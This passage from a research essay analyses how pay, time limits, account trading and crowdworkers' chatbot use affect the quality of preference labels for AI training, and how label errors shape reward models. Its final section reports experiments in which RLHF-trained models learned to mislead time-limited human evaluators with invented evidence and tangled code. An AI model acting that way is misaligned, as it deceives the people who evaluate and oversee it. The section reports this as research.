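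These dismissals could have affected the labels in two ways, though they are not evidence that the labels were bad. First, content moderators had to maintain 97 percent accuracy while GlobalLogic discouraged them from asking one another too many questions, so they may have had to guess what unclear instructions meant. Second, the layoffs may have made workers hurry. A contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, with so many layoffs, people felt they could do nothing except meet the time limit, however ridiculous it was. Fear of losing a job encourages care only when the vendor dismisses people for carelessness, and workers who believe it dismisses them for slowness will rush.

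An analyst could check whether time per task fell after the layoffs. The average might also fall because GlobalLogic had let slower workers go, so the analyst should compare the same workers' times on tasks of similar length.

The case for blaming pressure from a powerful buyer is strongest for Google's raters, though most of the evidence there concerns time limits and training, and fast growth probably contributed to the problems.

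### Gibberish from Scale's "experts"

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" program was supposed to provide Google with specialists in relevant fields. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about the program covering March 2023 to April 2024, and Landymore summarizes its report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The documents described large amounts of "spam", including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", presumably explanations that contributors had a chatbot write.

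Former contractors told Inc. that many contributors lacked the degrees the work called for and that nobody checked. A former manager at Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, said the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team, and they spammed every task. Many spammers got paid anyway. Some of those Scale caught returned by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

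Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Its reply and the contractors' accounts can both be largely true, because reviewers could have removed spam after it was submitted. If 30 percent of submissions were spam and reviewers passed all the good work, catching 90 percent of the spam would leave about 4 percent in what Google received, while catching half would leave about 18 percent. The former manager said there were too few people to track the spammers down, which makes a very high catch rate doubtful. Google's records of the work it rejected would be better evidence than either account.

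Scale's countermeasures were crude. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect chatbot text. Some memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban removes honest workers, and spammers can evade it with a VPN.

Weak screening, fast growth and pay that did not depend on the quality of the work are more likely causes of this failure than low pay. One former contributor said that people "made so much money" and that Scale hired "everybody who could breathe". A higher rate would have attracted more spammers unless Scale had also checked qualifications. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes similar haste in the company's handling of documents. Anyone with the link could open confidential project files and edit some of them. Google's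 size as a customer may have contributed to the hurry, since Scale struggled to meet its demands, but that pressure was on volume rather than wages.

### Accounts for sale

A vendor can verify a worker's identity and still not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people trading verified accounts for Outlier and similar platforms through Facebook and WhatsApp. Outlier pays customary local rates, so a European or American account can be valuable to someone in Kenya or India. Some people buy accounts outright, while others work on someone else's account and split the earnings.

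The reporters first posed as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for their details and began opening an Outlier account through a residential proxy, which makes a user appear to connect from a private home in another country. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they did not find out whether the account would have passed. They then tried to buy an account advertised at $70. They paid $100, but the seller demanded another $50 and never delivered the account. Some advertisements are therefore scams, so counting advertisements would overstate the number of accounts that buyers receive.

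Workers provided better evidence. When the reporters offered 40 percent of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the tasks, one man in Nairobi sent images of his work on an Italian account, including the address of the Italian proxy. Another Kenyan said a Canadian account owner gave him 50 percent. At the $35 an hour one seller advertised, an equal split would give the worker and the idle owner $17.50 each.

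Outlier did not answer the reporters' specific questions, but said it verifies every contributor's identity, uses behavioral signals and other safeguards, and investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. One man who managed a team of workers said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the safeguards evidently catch some of this trade.

The hidden worker may be competent. A Kenyan mathematician could grade algebra better than the Italian who owns the account. The damage is greater when the developer wants to know what Italians prefer, or relies on a degree that only the account's owner holds. Hidden workers can also lead a developer to count the same judgment many times. If one team works on 40 accounts and its answers have a correlation of 0.5, those accounts are worth about two independent workers by the earlier formula for shared conditions, but their agreement would look like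 strong confirmation.

A login from an unexpected country is the obvious warning sign, but residential proxies can hide a user's location, and honest workers trigger the same warning when they travel. Accounts that share a device or a payment destination are more suspicious, although members of one household may share both. A sudden change in skill is also worth investigating. A worker who wrote fluent Italian on the entry test and now makes beginners' mistakes may have sold the account, but one who has improved may have learned the job.

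The trade in accounts depends on weak identity checks and on differences in pay between countries. Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, so experienced workers there lost a legitimate way to do these tasks. AlgorithmWatch suggests this may explain why so many of the people it spoke to were Kenyan. Paying everyone the same rate would remove much of the reason to buy a foreign account, but it would not help people the platforms exclude altogether.

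### Workers who use chatbots

Workers can also use a language model to do the task. In 2023, researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize scientific abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used one. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a program trained to recognize machine-written text. It covers only one site and a task that chatbots do especially well.

The best recent measurement is much lower, with about 9 percent of participants submitting answers consistent with help from AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter this. It comes from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which analyzed keystrokes from 928 participants in three studies on Prolific between May and July 2025. A program flagged people who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked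 whether each flagged person's keystrokes could have produced the final text.

The two figures come from different sites, tasks and methods, so they do not show that chatbot use has fallen. In *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, Mechanical Turk workers reported using these tools much more often than workers on Prolific or Clickworker, which suggests that the site matters a great deal. Reported use did not change between the survey's two rounds. The 9 percent figure may also be too low, since someone can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and retype it.

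Researchers who collect written answers often miss chatbot use by crowdworkers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had, which may mean that newer researchers overlook it. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

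Chatbot use is harder to catch with ordinary quality checks than gibberish, because the work often looks better than honest work. In the Prolific studies, apparent cheaters outperformed the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large puts the average cheater ahead of about 93 percent of honest participants. A vendor that pays bonuses for passing gold questions might reward the cheaters. But the apparent cheaters also answered related questionnaire items less consistently and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant.

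These measurements come from written tasks, so they apply best to feedback workers who write sample answers, corrections or grading criteria. A preference label requires only a click, so a worker can paste both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and choose accordingly, without leaving any text to check. The vendor might still notice the worker copying text out of the page, or find that the worker's choices match one model's unusually closely. But a careful worker may also agree with a good model most of the time, so a close match is useful evidence mainly on comparisons where people and the model tend to differ.

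How much chatbot use by workers harms the data depends on what the developer is buying. Many current models can check code or arithmetic better than a hurried rater, so a worker who uses one may return more accurate labels. Velutharambath and colleagues likewise consider chatbot use less worrying in factual tasks. The harm is greater when the developer wants to know what people find helpful or offensive, because the labels then reflect a model's output instead of a person's opinion. Many workers also use the same few models, so the errors will lean in the same direction.

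Workers on piece rates earn more by using a chatbot, just as they do by rushing, because they finish more tasks an hour. But none of these measurements varied pay, so they cannot show how much of the behavior is due to piece rates, low pay or convenience.

### Using the warning signs

| Sign | Possible problem | Common false alarm | Useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short task times | Guessing or skimming | Practice, or an obviously bad answer | Compare the worker's times on long and short answers |
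| Times bunched at the limit | Rushing, or idling to claim the full time | A well-chosen limit | Allow more time on a random set of tasks |
| Same wording from many workers | Chatbot text or a shared script | A template in the guidelines | Compare tasks that don't use the template |
| Sudden change in skill | A new person on the account, or a chatbot | Training, illness or a new kind of task | Repeat the entry test live |
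| Mismatched or shared locations | Account trading | Travel, a shared home or a privacy tool | Check devices and payments, then ask the worker |
| Pasted text or few keystrokes | Chatbot use | Dictation, or drafting in another program | Compare the typing record with the final text |

A vendor that relies on a single sign can accuse more honest workers than dishonest ones, even if the sign is usually right. If 90 of 1,000 workers use chatbots against the rules, a detector that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else will flag 72 rule-breakers and 91 honest workers. If the vendor waits for a second sign that is equally accurate and unrelated to the first, it will identify about 58 rule-breakers and accuse only about 9 honest workers. This doesn't work with related signs such as style and fluency, because formal, polished English may trigger both.

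Many researchers act on weaker evidence. Velutharambath and colleagues found that, among the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use, 64 percent had relied on an AI-like writing style and 64 percent on unusually fast work. Seventeen had rejected submissions, and seven had withheld payment. Eleven had instead set the suspect answers aside for separate analysis. A vendor can also set suspect labels aside and still pay for them while it investigates, which protects the data without denying honest workers pay over a false alarm.

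## How to test whether buyer power lowered data quality

Low-paid workers have produced bad data in several of the cases above, but that doesn't show that buyer power was the cause. Pay can be low in a competitive market if many people want the work. A vendor growing too fast may collect bad labels whatever it pays, as Scale did from well-paid spammers. Low-paying projects also tend to involve different tasks from high-paying ones. A test should compare a project's labels with those it would have produced if more buyers had competed for its workers.

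Nobody appears to have published that comparison for feedback work. Dube and colleagues measured buyer power on Mechanical Turk, but they cite the argument that such power leads to small, low-quality datasets without testing it. The closest evidence is probably the spot-the-difference task of Ho, Suri and colleagues, in which bonuses improved the work and higher pay attracted few extra workers. But finding differences between two pictures is very different from judging a chatbot's answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that public preference data usually lack any record of workload, breaks or what a worker had been doing beforehand, so outsiders can do little to test this with existing datasets.

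### Separating the causes

The effect of buyer power on accuracy can be written as

(change in pay caused by buyer power) × (change in accuracy per unit of pay) + effects that bypass pay.

If buyer power lowers pay by 20 percent and each 10 percent cut in pay lowers accuracy by half a point, then buyer power lowers accuracy by one point through pay. If either effect is zero, buyer power does not lower accuracy through pay, however large the other effect is.

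Short time limits can reduce accuracy even when the hourly rate stays the same. Lim and Huang (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, limited how long crowdworkers could view each image they had to classify. Longer limits had less effect. Combining several workers' answers preserved data quality despite the limits and identified the images that needed more time. Combining answers is less promising when raters have three minutes to audit a medical answer, because they may all miss the same false claim. Time limits also aren't always a sign of buyer power. Lim and Huang recommend them to make flat payments fairer, since earlier projects had overpaid workers by 168 percent in one case and underpaid them by 16 percent in another.

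Poor instructions can do more damage than low pay. In the experiment by Laux and colleagues, clear rules improved accuracy more than five times as much as a bonus did. A buyer that faces competition can also write vague instructions, but its workers can more easily leave or complain. Workers who fear dismissal may not report a faulty guideline, which can then produce the same error in everyone's labels. High turnover can also lower accuracy, even when people leave for reasons other than pay.

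An analyst has to decide which of these conditions result from buyer power. If a buyer used its power to impose short time limits, comparing only projects with equal limits would hide part of that power's effect on data quality. But if the limits came from a product deadline, an analyst who ignored them would wrongly attribute the deadline's effect to buyer power.

### Four study designs

#### Randomizing pay within a project

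The most informative design varies pay twice, as Herbst did with 3,030 data-entry workers on Prolific. Herbst let them choose between 3 cents per correct sentence and a randomly assigned fixed rate from $1.20 to $21 an hour. Some who accepted a lower fixed rate got a surprise raise to $21 before they started.

The surprise raise had no meaningful effect on output, but low initial offers attracted less productive workers. Among workers who all ended up on $21, those who had accepted $1.20 to $3.00 typed $4.62 worth of correct sentences an hour, while those who had accepted $10.80 or more typed $6.56 worth. However, the piece-rate alternative suits fast typists, so this selection may be weaker on a labeling project that doesn't offer one.

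A vendor could extend the trial proposed earlier, which compares offers of $16 and $21 an hour, by giving half of the workers who accept $16 a raise to $21. Comparing these workers with those still on $16 would show how pay affects effort. To see how the offered wage affects who joins, the vendor could compare them with the workers who were offered $21 from the start. The vendor should also count the people who quit, since losing them may be part of the harm.

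If workers compared rates on a forum, those paid $16 might become careless out of resentment, which would spoil the trial. The trial would also overstate what more competition could achieve, because a single vendor that raises pay can attract good graders from its rivals. If every vendor raised pay, the industry would gain only the people it drew from other kinds of work.

#### Following the same workers through a pay cut

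A second design could use a pay cut like the one Mercor made when it replaced the Musen project with the lower-paid Nova. A researcher would compare each worker's accuracy before and after the cut, then subtract the change among similar workers whose pay stayed the same.

The project's average accuracy alone could give the wrong answer. Suppose 60 workers get 90 percent of gold questions right and 40 get 70 percent, for an average of 82 percent. A pay cut makes everyone 2 percentage points less accurate, and half of the weaker group leaves. The average rises to 83 percent even though every remaining worker is less accurate. If workers from the stronger group leave instead, the average falls by more than 2 points.

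Changing tasks or weekly hours at the same time would also confound the comparison, and Nova reportedly changed the hours. Even an unconfounded comparison would measure the reaction to a pay cut, which Yin and colleagues found to be worse than the effect of low pay alone.

#### Using a large customer's exit

Google and OpenAI reportedly left Scale to protect their secrets, a reason unrelated to how well its workers labeled, so their exit could help test the effect of buyer power. Workers who had relied on those two customers' projects lost more of their alternatives than other Scale workers did, and the remaining customers may have gained power over them as a result. A researcher could track the quality of both groups' work on the remaining customers' tasks.

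A researcher would first check whether the two groups' accuracy had moved together before the exit. A harder problem is that losing customers also reduces demand for labor, which lowers pay even in a competitive market. The best workers may have followed the work to Surge or Handshake, and the exit could have improved their options. The exit would be useless for this test if bad labels caused it.

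#### Comparing platforms around a pay floor

When a minimum pay rate takes effect on one platform before another, researchers can compare how accuracy changes on each. If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent on the platform with the minimum rate and from 80 to 82 percent on the other, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points.

*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studies a similar rollout at the ride-hailing company Lyft. In February 2024 Lyft guaranteed drivers at least 70 percent of what riders paid each week, after outside fees. The guarantee began in major markets and reached the rest of the country three months later. Using data on 47 million rides in one major market and two neighboring ones, the researchers found that the change increased drivers' weekly hours by 8.6 to 33.3 percent, depending on the model.

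The wide range shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Lyft also began showing drivers how it divided each fare, so the guarantee was not the only change. Drivers could choose where to work, and some also drove for competitors. A pay floor for feedback workers would raise the same problems. Careful raters might move from the uncovered platform to the covered one, making the first look worse and the second better. A vendor might also respond by tightening time limits or sending tasks to countries without a floor.

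### How many workers a trial needs

Suppose workers on the lower rate get 80 percent of checked labels right, and a trial should detect a rise to 83 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference. The number of labels each group needs is

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. This comes to 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.141) / 0.0009, or about 2,630 labels.

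That number is enough only if every label comes from a different worker. Labels from the same worker resemble one another, so the number has to be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of checked labels per worker and *r* is the correlation between them. This is the adjustment used earlier for workers who share conditions. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in workers' underlying accuracy.

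| Checked labels per worker | Workers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 381 |
| 50 | 182 |
| 500 | 137 |

Checking 500 labels per worker instead of 50 reduces the number of workers needed by only a quarter. A vendor needs to recruit at least 130 people per group to run this trial, however many labels it checks.

Randomizing whole teams requires many more workers. If each team has 50 members, the vendor checks 50 labels from each, and labels from different teammates have a correlation of just 0.01, the trial needs about 30 teams, or 1,500 workers, on each pay rate. Comparing two platforms gives weaker evidence, because anything else that changes data quality on one of them can look like an effect of pay.

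These figures assume gold questions whose answers are certain. If the vendor instead measures the same difference in care by how often workers agree with an expert, it needs about 8,900 independent labels per group on clear comparisons and 169,000 on close ones, before adjusting for workers who each supply several labels. A trial on close comparisons is therefore impractical for most vendors, although those may be the labels a developer most wants to improve.

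### A rough estimate from existing evidence

Until someone runs such a trial, the best available estimate combines studies of different workers. In ordinary labor markets, pay is 12 to 42 percent below the value of the work, according to estimates in *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power*. On Mechanical Turk, the gap would be about 83 percent if requesters used all their power.

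Two experiments estimate how pay affects accuracy. In Laux and colleagues' experiment, a bonus worth two thirds of base pay was associated with a 1.9-point gain. Robertson and Yoon found a 7.5-point gain when base pay tripled, but they did not assign workers at random. If accuracy rises by the same amount each time pay doubles, these results imply gains of 2.6 and 4.7 points per doubling. The table shows what would follow from these estimates if pay rose to the full value of the work.

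| Pay below value | Rise in pay | Gain in accuracy (Laux and colleagues) | Gain in accuracy (Robertson and Yoon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 14% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 42% | 72% | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 83% | 500% | 6.7 points | 12.2 points |

The bottom row extrapolates both experiments far beyond the raises they tested, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The first two rows are more plausible for vendors that hire people for weeks, and they suggest a loss of between half a point and four points. A trial designed to detect a three-point loss could easily miss a loss in that range. Detecting a one-point loss would take about 24,600 labels per group, even if all the labels were independent.

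The estimate may be too low because it mostly leaves out selection. Laux and colleagues assigned the bonus to people who had already signed up, so it could change their effort but not who took part. In Herbst's experiment, a 10 percent higher offer raised the average output of those who accepted by 0.95 percent. At that rate, a 72 percent raise would increase average output by about 5 percent, though output here combines speed with accuracy. Neither pay experiment lasted long enough for turnover to matter. Extra effort can also make more difference when checking a legal argument than when sorting photographs of doorways at three seconds each.

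There are equally good reasons to think the estimate is too high. The bonus in the Laux experiment depended on accuracy, whereas competition might simply raise the hourly rate, and Herbst's unconditional surprise raise barely changed output. Competition also wouldn't raise pay fully to the current value of the work, because as buyers hired more people, each additional hour would be worth less to them. Pay would settle between its current level and that value. Finally, developers discard some bad labels before training, so part of any loss in accuracy never reaches the model.

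### Evidence from hospitals and nursing homes

Larger effects appear in other jobs where pay is held down. *Can Pay Regulation Kill?* (Propper and van Reenen, 2010) studied English hospitals, where regulation kept nurses' pay nearly the same across the country while wages in other local jobs varied. Within hospitals over time, a 10 percent increase in those local wages was associated with a 7 percent increase in deaths among emergency heart attack patients. If 20 in 100 such patients would otherwise have died, a 7 percent increase would raise that to 21.4 in 100.

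The hospital result is good evidence that quality can suffer when pay falls behind what workers could earn elsewhere. But the nurses had improving alternatives nearby, whereas feedback buyers may have power because their workers' alternatives are poor. The result therefore fits expert graders better than general raters with few options.

The nursing-home evidence is closer to the question, because it shows what happened when low pay rose. Ruffini (2020), in *Worker earnings, service quality, and firm profitability*, used changes in US minimum wages between 1991 and 2017 and compared nursing homes in neighboring counties with different minimums. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage had these effects:

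| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Nursing assistants' earnings | up 1.2 to 2.0% |
| Inspection violations | down 1 to 2% |
| Residents with moderate to severe pressure ulcers | down 1.7% |
| Deaths in nursing homes | down 3.1 to 3.3% |

Fewer workers left, and more new hires stayed at least three months. Ruffini found no significant fall in low-skilled employment, as one would expect if employers had some power over pay, though other explanations are possible. The makeup of the workforce did not change noticeably. Ruffini therefore attributes the improvement to better retention and more effort from existing workers, but acknowledges that the data can't fully separate the two.

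Nursing homes resemble feedback work in that buyers can't easily judge quality when they pay for it. Turnover is also high, with 62 to 86 percent of nursing assistants changing employers each year. But an assistant who stays gets to know particular residents, and a missed warning sign can kill someone. A rater who stays learns the guidelines, but other raters or a later check can still correct the rater's mistakes. So the size of the effect on deaths is a poor guide to the size of any effect on labels.

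The result also seems to depend on who pays for the raise. American homes charged private residents more and admitted more of them, so their profits did not fall significantly. Ruffini cites a study by Giupponi and Machin in which a higher minimum wage increased violations at British homes, which had little freedom to raise prices. A vendor with a fixed price per label may likewise be unable to charge the developer more if it has to pay raters more. It may then spend less on training and review, and the labels could get worse.

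### Would a large buyer protect its own data?

A large developer has strong reasons to protect the quality of its labels. It trains its own models on them, so it bears much of the harm when they are bad. It also buys labels repeatedly, so it can learn which vendors and workers are reliable and reward them with more work. Clear rules and good training cost about the same for a thousand labels as for a million, so they are cheapest per label for the largest buyer. Weak competition can also encourage training, because trained workers are less likely to take their skills to a rival.

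Such a buyer might still pay little, but only where low pay did no harm it cared about. Suppose a label costs $1 and a raise of two thirds adds 1.9 points of accuracy, as in the Laux experiment. For 100 labels, the buyer pays $67 more and gets about two more correct labels, which cost about $35 each. If the errors are random, the buyer would do better to spend the money on additional labels. For a grader who checks drug doses, preventing an error might be worth more than $35, and the buyer would then raise pay.

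If this argument is right, the pay cuts that researchers can observe will mostly be on projects where pay has little effect on data quality. A study of Nova's video labelers might correctly find no effect, but that result wouldn't show how the same cut would affect medical grading.

The argument is weakest when the buyer can't see what it is losing. *How Humans Help LLMs* and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* both describe the link between the quality of preference labels and a model's later performance as unclear. The savings from a pay cut show up in that month's accounts, but a developer may notice a fault months after the project ended and have no way to trace it to the cut. Some of the harm also falls on users, who had no part in the decision.

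It fails more directly when a vendor that receives a fixed price per label sets the raters' pay, because the vendor has little reason to pay for care that the developer won't notice. The developer could prevent this by specifying the pay and checking the labels itself, but a company that hired a vendor to avoid managing raters may do neither.

Companies also don't always find the most profitable policy. In *If higher pay is profitable, why is it so rare?*, Rahmandad and Ton start from case studies suggesting that mass-market service firms can combine good profits with living wages and stable schedules, and observe that few do. Those firms are not AI developers, and the successful cases may not be typical, but they are a reason not to assume that a developer's low rates must be right for its data.

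A developer could test the argument that large buyers protect quality by running small pay trials on several of its own projects. If the argument holds, the projects where higher pay improves labels most should already pay best relative to workers' alternatives. If there is no such pattern, whoever set the rates was probably not weighing quality against cost.

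## How to trace label errors into a trained model

When low pay lowers a dataset's accuracy by two points, the harm depends on how the errors affect training. Random errors mostly weaken what a model learns, while systematic errors can teach it something false.

### What random errors do to a learned preference

Suppose 80 percent of careful judges prefer answer A, and the workers' attentive share *a* is 0.7, so they flip a coin on three comparisons in ten. The share of labels that favor A is

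0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

A reward model learns to give A a lead in score equal to the log-odds of the share of labels favoring A. Careful labels would give a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, while these labels give ln(0.71/0.29), or 0.90. The model still scores A higher, but the lead is about a third smaller.

When label errors weaken a reward model's preference for the right answer, adding more labels doesn't restore that preference. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped 20 or 40 percent of the labels on a single comparison with a clear right answer, then trained a reward model on them. The probability the model gave the right answer settled near 80 and 60 percent, respectively.

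Careless labels shrink the lead most when the preference is strong. If 95 percent of careful judges prefer A, the lead falls from 2.94 to 1.48, and even a unanimous preference produces a lead of at most 1.73. This makes a dangerous answer harder to distinguish from one that is only slightly worse.

A developer can offset some of this shrinkage by lowering β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. In theory, training multiplies the model's original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(lead/β), so a lower β increases the effect of a small lead. But a single β can't correct for carelessness that varies by type of answer. If workers guess mainly on long technical answers, the model will learn weaker preferences about those than about greetings.

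### When careless labels are the better buy

To recover the careful judges' view, an analyst subtracts the coin flips from the recorded share and divides by *a*. The division also magnifies the sampling error. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so near an even split a buyer needs 1/*a*² times as many labels for the same precision. With *a* at 0.7, that is about twice as many. (When careful judges split 80 to 20, it is 2.6 times.)

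A buyer can therefore rationally accept careless labels if they cost less than about half as much as careful ones. By the same rule, a 24 percent pay cut, like Mercor's from $21 to $16 an hour, saves money as long as the attentive share stays above 87 percent of its old level. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would meet that condition. This assumes that pay is the buyer's only cost and that workers label at the same speed.

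Carelessness alone rarely makes labels cheap enough for the buyer to break even. On a piece rate, a careless label costs the same as a careful one, so the buyer gets less for its money. On hourly pay, carelessness saves some time. If a careful comparison takes four minutes and a guess takes one, workers who guess 30 percent of the time average 3.1 minutes, which makes each label 22 percent cheaper. To break even, the buyer would also need an hourly rate 37 percent lower.

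Buyer power makes it harder to substitute more labels for better ones, because a large buyer raises the going rate when it hires more. A buyer that faces a labor supply elasticity of 4 must raise pay by about 19 percent to double the hours it hires, while one that faces an elasticity of 1 must double pay.

### What happens when researchers add errors

Experimenters usually flip a known share of labels. An annotator who guesses at random contradicts their own careful judgment half the time, so an attentive share of 0.7, with guesses on the other 30 percent, is equivalent to flipping 15 percent of labels. The following equivalents apply near an even split.

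| Labels flipped | Equivalent attentive share | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how label errors affect a trained model. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and flipped between 5 and 50 percent of the labels, so they knew which ones were wrong. They then trained a small language model on these labels to summarize posts or continue conversations, and measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which its answer scored higher than the untrained model's. Below 30 percent errors, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase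 lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45 percent errors but made it worse at 50 percent.

Gao and his coauthors concluded that the rate of errors matters, but not their type. However, they tested only errors with no consistent bias, such as random flips and mistakes on close comparisons, so the conclusion does not extend to systematic errors.

Newer experiments mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. When Wang and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in a public set of conversations, the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO fell from 85.4 to 69.8 percent. They also used reward models to pick the best of 20 answers. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the smaller of two reward models did worse than no selection, with a win rate of 43.9 percent.

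Scattered errors do less harm because correct labels on similar prompts outnumber them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), an audit by Google researchers of Anthropic's public preference data, found 3,873 training records that an AI judge marked as wrong. A model trained on the whole dataset agreed with only 41 percent of those labels, compared with 71 percent of clean ones, so it had often learned the opposite of what the worker recorded. Reversing or deleting the marked records, about 2.4 percent of the data, raised accuracy on held-out comparisons only from 68.5 to 69.0 percent.

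Song and colleagues looked for labels that conflicted with those on similar prompts. This method works for isolated mistakes but would miss a bias that all the workers share.

### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

Papers often say that more than 20 percent of preference labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues give a range of 20 to 40 percent and cite Gao and colleagues, whose table combines three kinds of figure, including how often AI judges and reward models departed from the reference preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* supports its "exceeding 20%" with four papers that the same table lists under reward models. A reward model may fail to predict a quarter of the labels because the model is poor rather than because the labels are noisy.

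The only row about human judges lists 19 to 37 percent and attributes it to crowd workers. The range comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which two people who compared the same chatbot answers disagreed 19 percent of the time excluding ties and 37 percent including them. The judges were mostly graduate students, whom the paper classes as experts, and the figures measure disagreement rather than error. Even if every disagreement came from one judge's mistake, two judges who each erred independently about 11 percent of the time would disagree 19 percent of the time.

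Other evidence suggests that real error rates are lower than the usual figure, though not negligible. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a study of a site where volunteers vote on anonymous answers, found that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 points less often than experts agreed with one another, and attributed most of that gap to voters' mistakes. Song and colleagues' AI judge faulted about 15 percent of randomly chosen training records, but that rate depends on the judge. Three AI judges from different companies all gave the same verdict on only 48 percent of the pairs of test records they reviewed.

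Another check is to correct suspect labels and see how much the trained model improves. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model rejected, which were 25 percent of Anthropic's conversations and 20 percent of a set of summaries. The win rate rose from 51.0 to 55.7 on conversations but only from 59.4 to 60.2 on summaries. When Wang and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels on summaries, DPO lost more than seven points. The models differ, but if a fifth of the original summary labels had been wrong, correcting them would probably have gained more than 0.8 points.

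The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent, which seems more defensible than 20 to 40 percent. None of these figures describes the private data that developers buy from vendors today.

### Errors that lean one way

The table compares two kinds of carelessness on 30 percent of the labels, assuming that 60 percent of careful judges prefer a short answer to a long one. The last column also assumes that β is 0.1, that the original model gave both answers equally often, and that training reaches its theoretical optimum.

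| Labels | Share for the short answer | Its lead in score | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 30% coin flips | 57% | 0.28 | 94% |
| 30% always choose the longer | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |

Random labels barely change the result, but the habit of choosing the longer answer reverses it. Doubling the number of labels would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong preference. With this habit in the data, training would reverse any majority preference for short answers held by fewer than 71 percent of careful judges.

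Real preference data contain biases of this kind. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimated which labels pushed a reward model toward long or flattering answers, and had people rejudge the most suspect comparisons. The results suggest that such labels are not uncommon in Anthropic's data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sharma and co-authors, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to choose answers that matched a user's views.

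These studies don't compare hurried workers with unhurried ones, so they can't show how much of the bias comes from time limits or low pay. Well-paid raters with plenty of time may also prefer answers that agree with them. But a rater who has no time to check an answer's claims must judge it mostly by its length, tone and confidence.

### Experiments on misleading time-limited judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments on this danger in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the first, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the second for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked code in a pilot. Thirty-five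 people hired through Upwork then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The evaluators noticed fewer mistakes because the trained models invented more convincing evidence or wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

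Poor pay does not explain these mistakes. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct judgment of an answer and $1.50 for each incorrect one, which is at least $30 an hour even if each took the full three minutes. They used all the time allowed for judging answers, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. The experiment had no group without a time limit, so we cannot tell how much of the problem the deadline caused. The reward models were not trained on these evaluators' judgments, and one was trained on judgments made without a time limit.

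Later work has seriously weakened the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The language model saw only a short opening portion of each story, which lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. As a result, it could rarely learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

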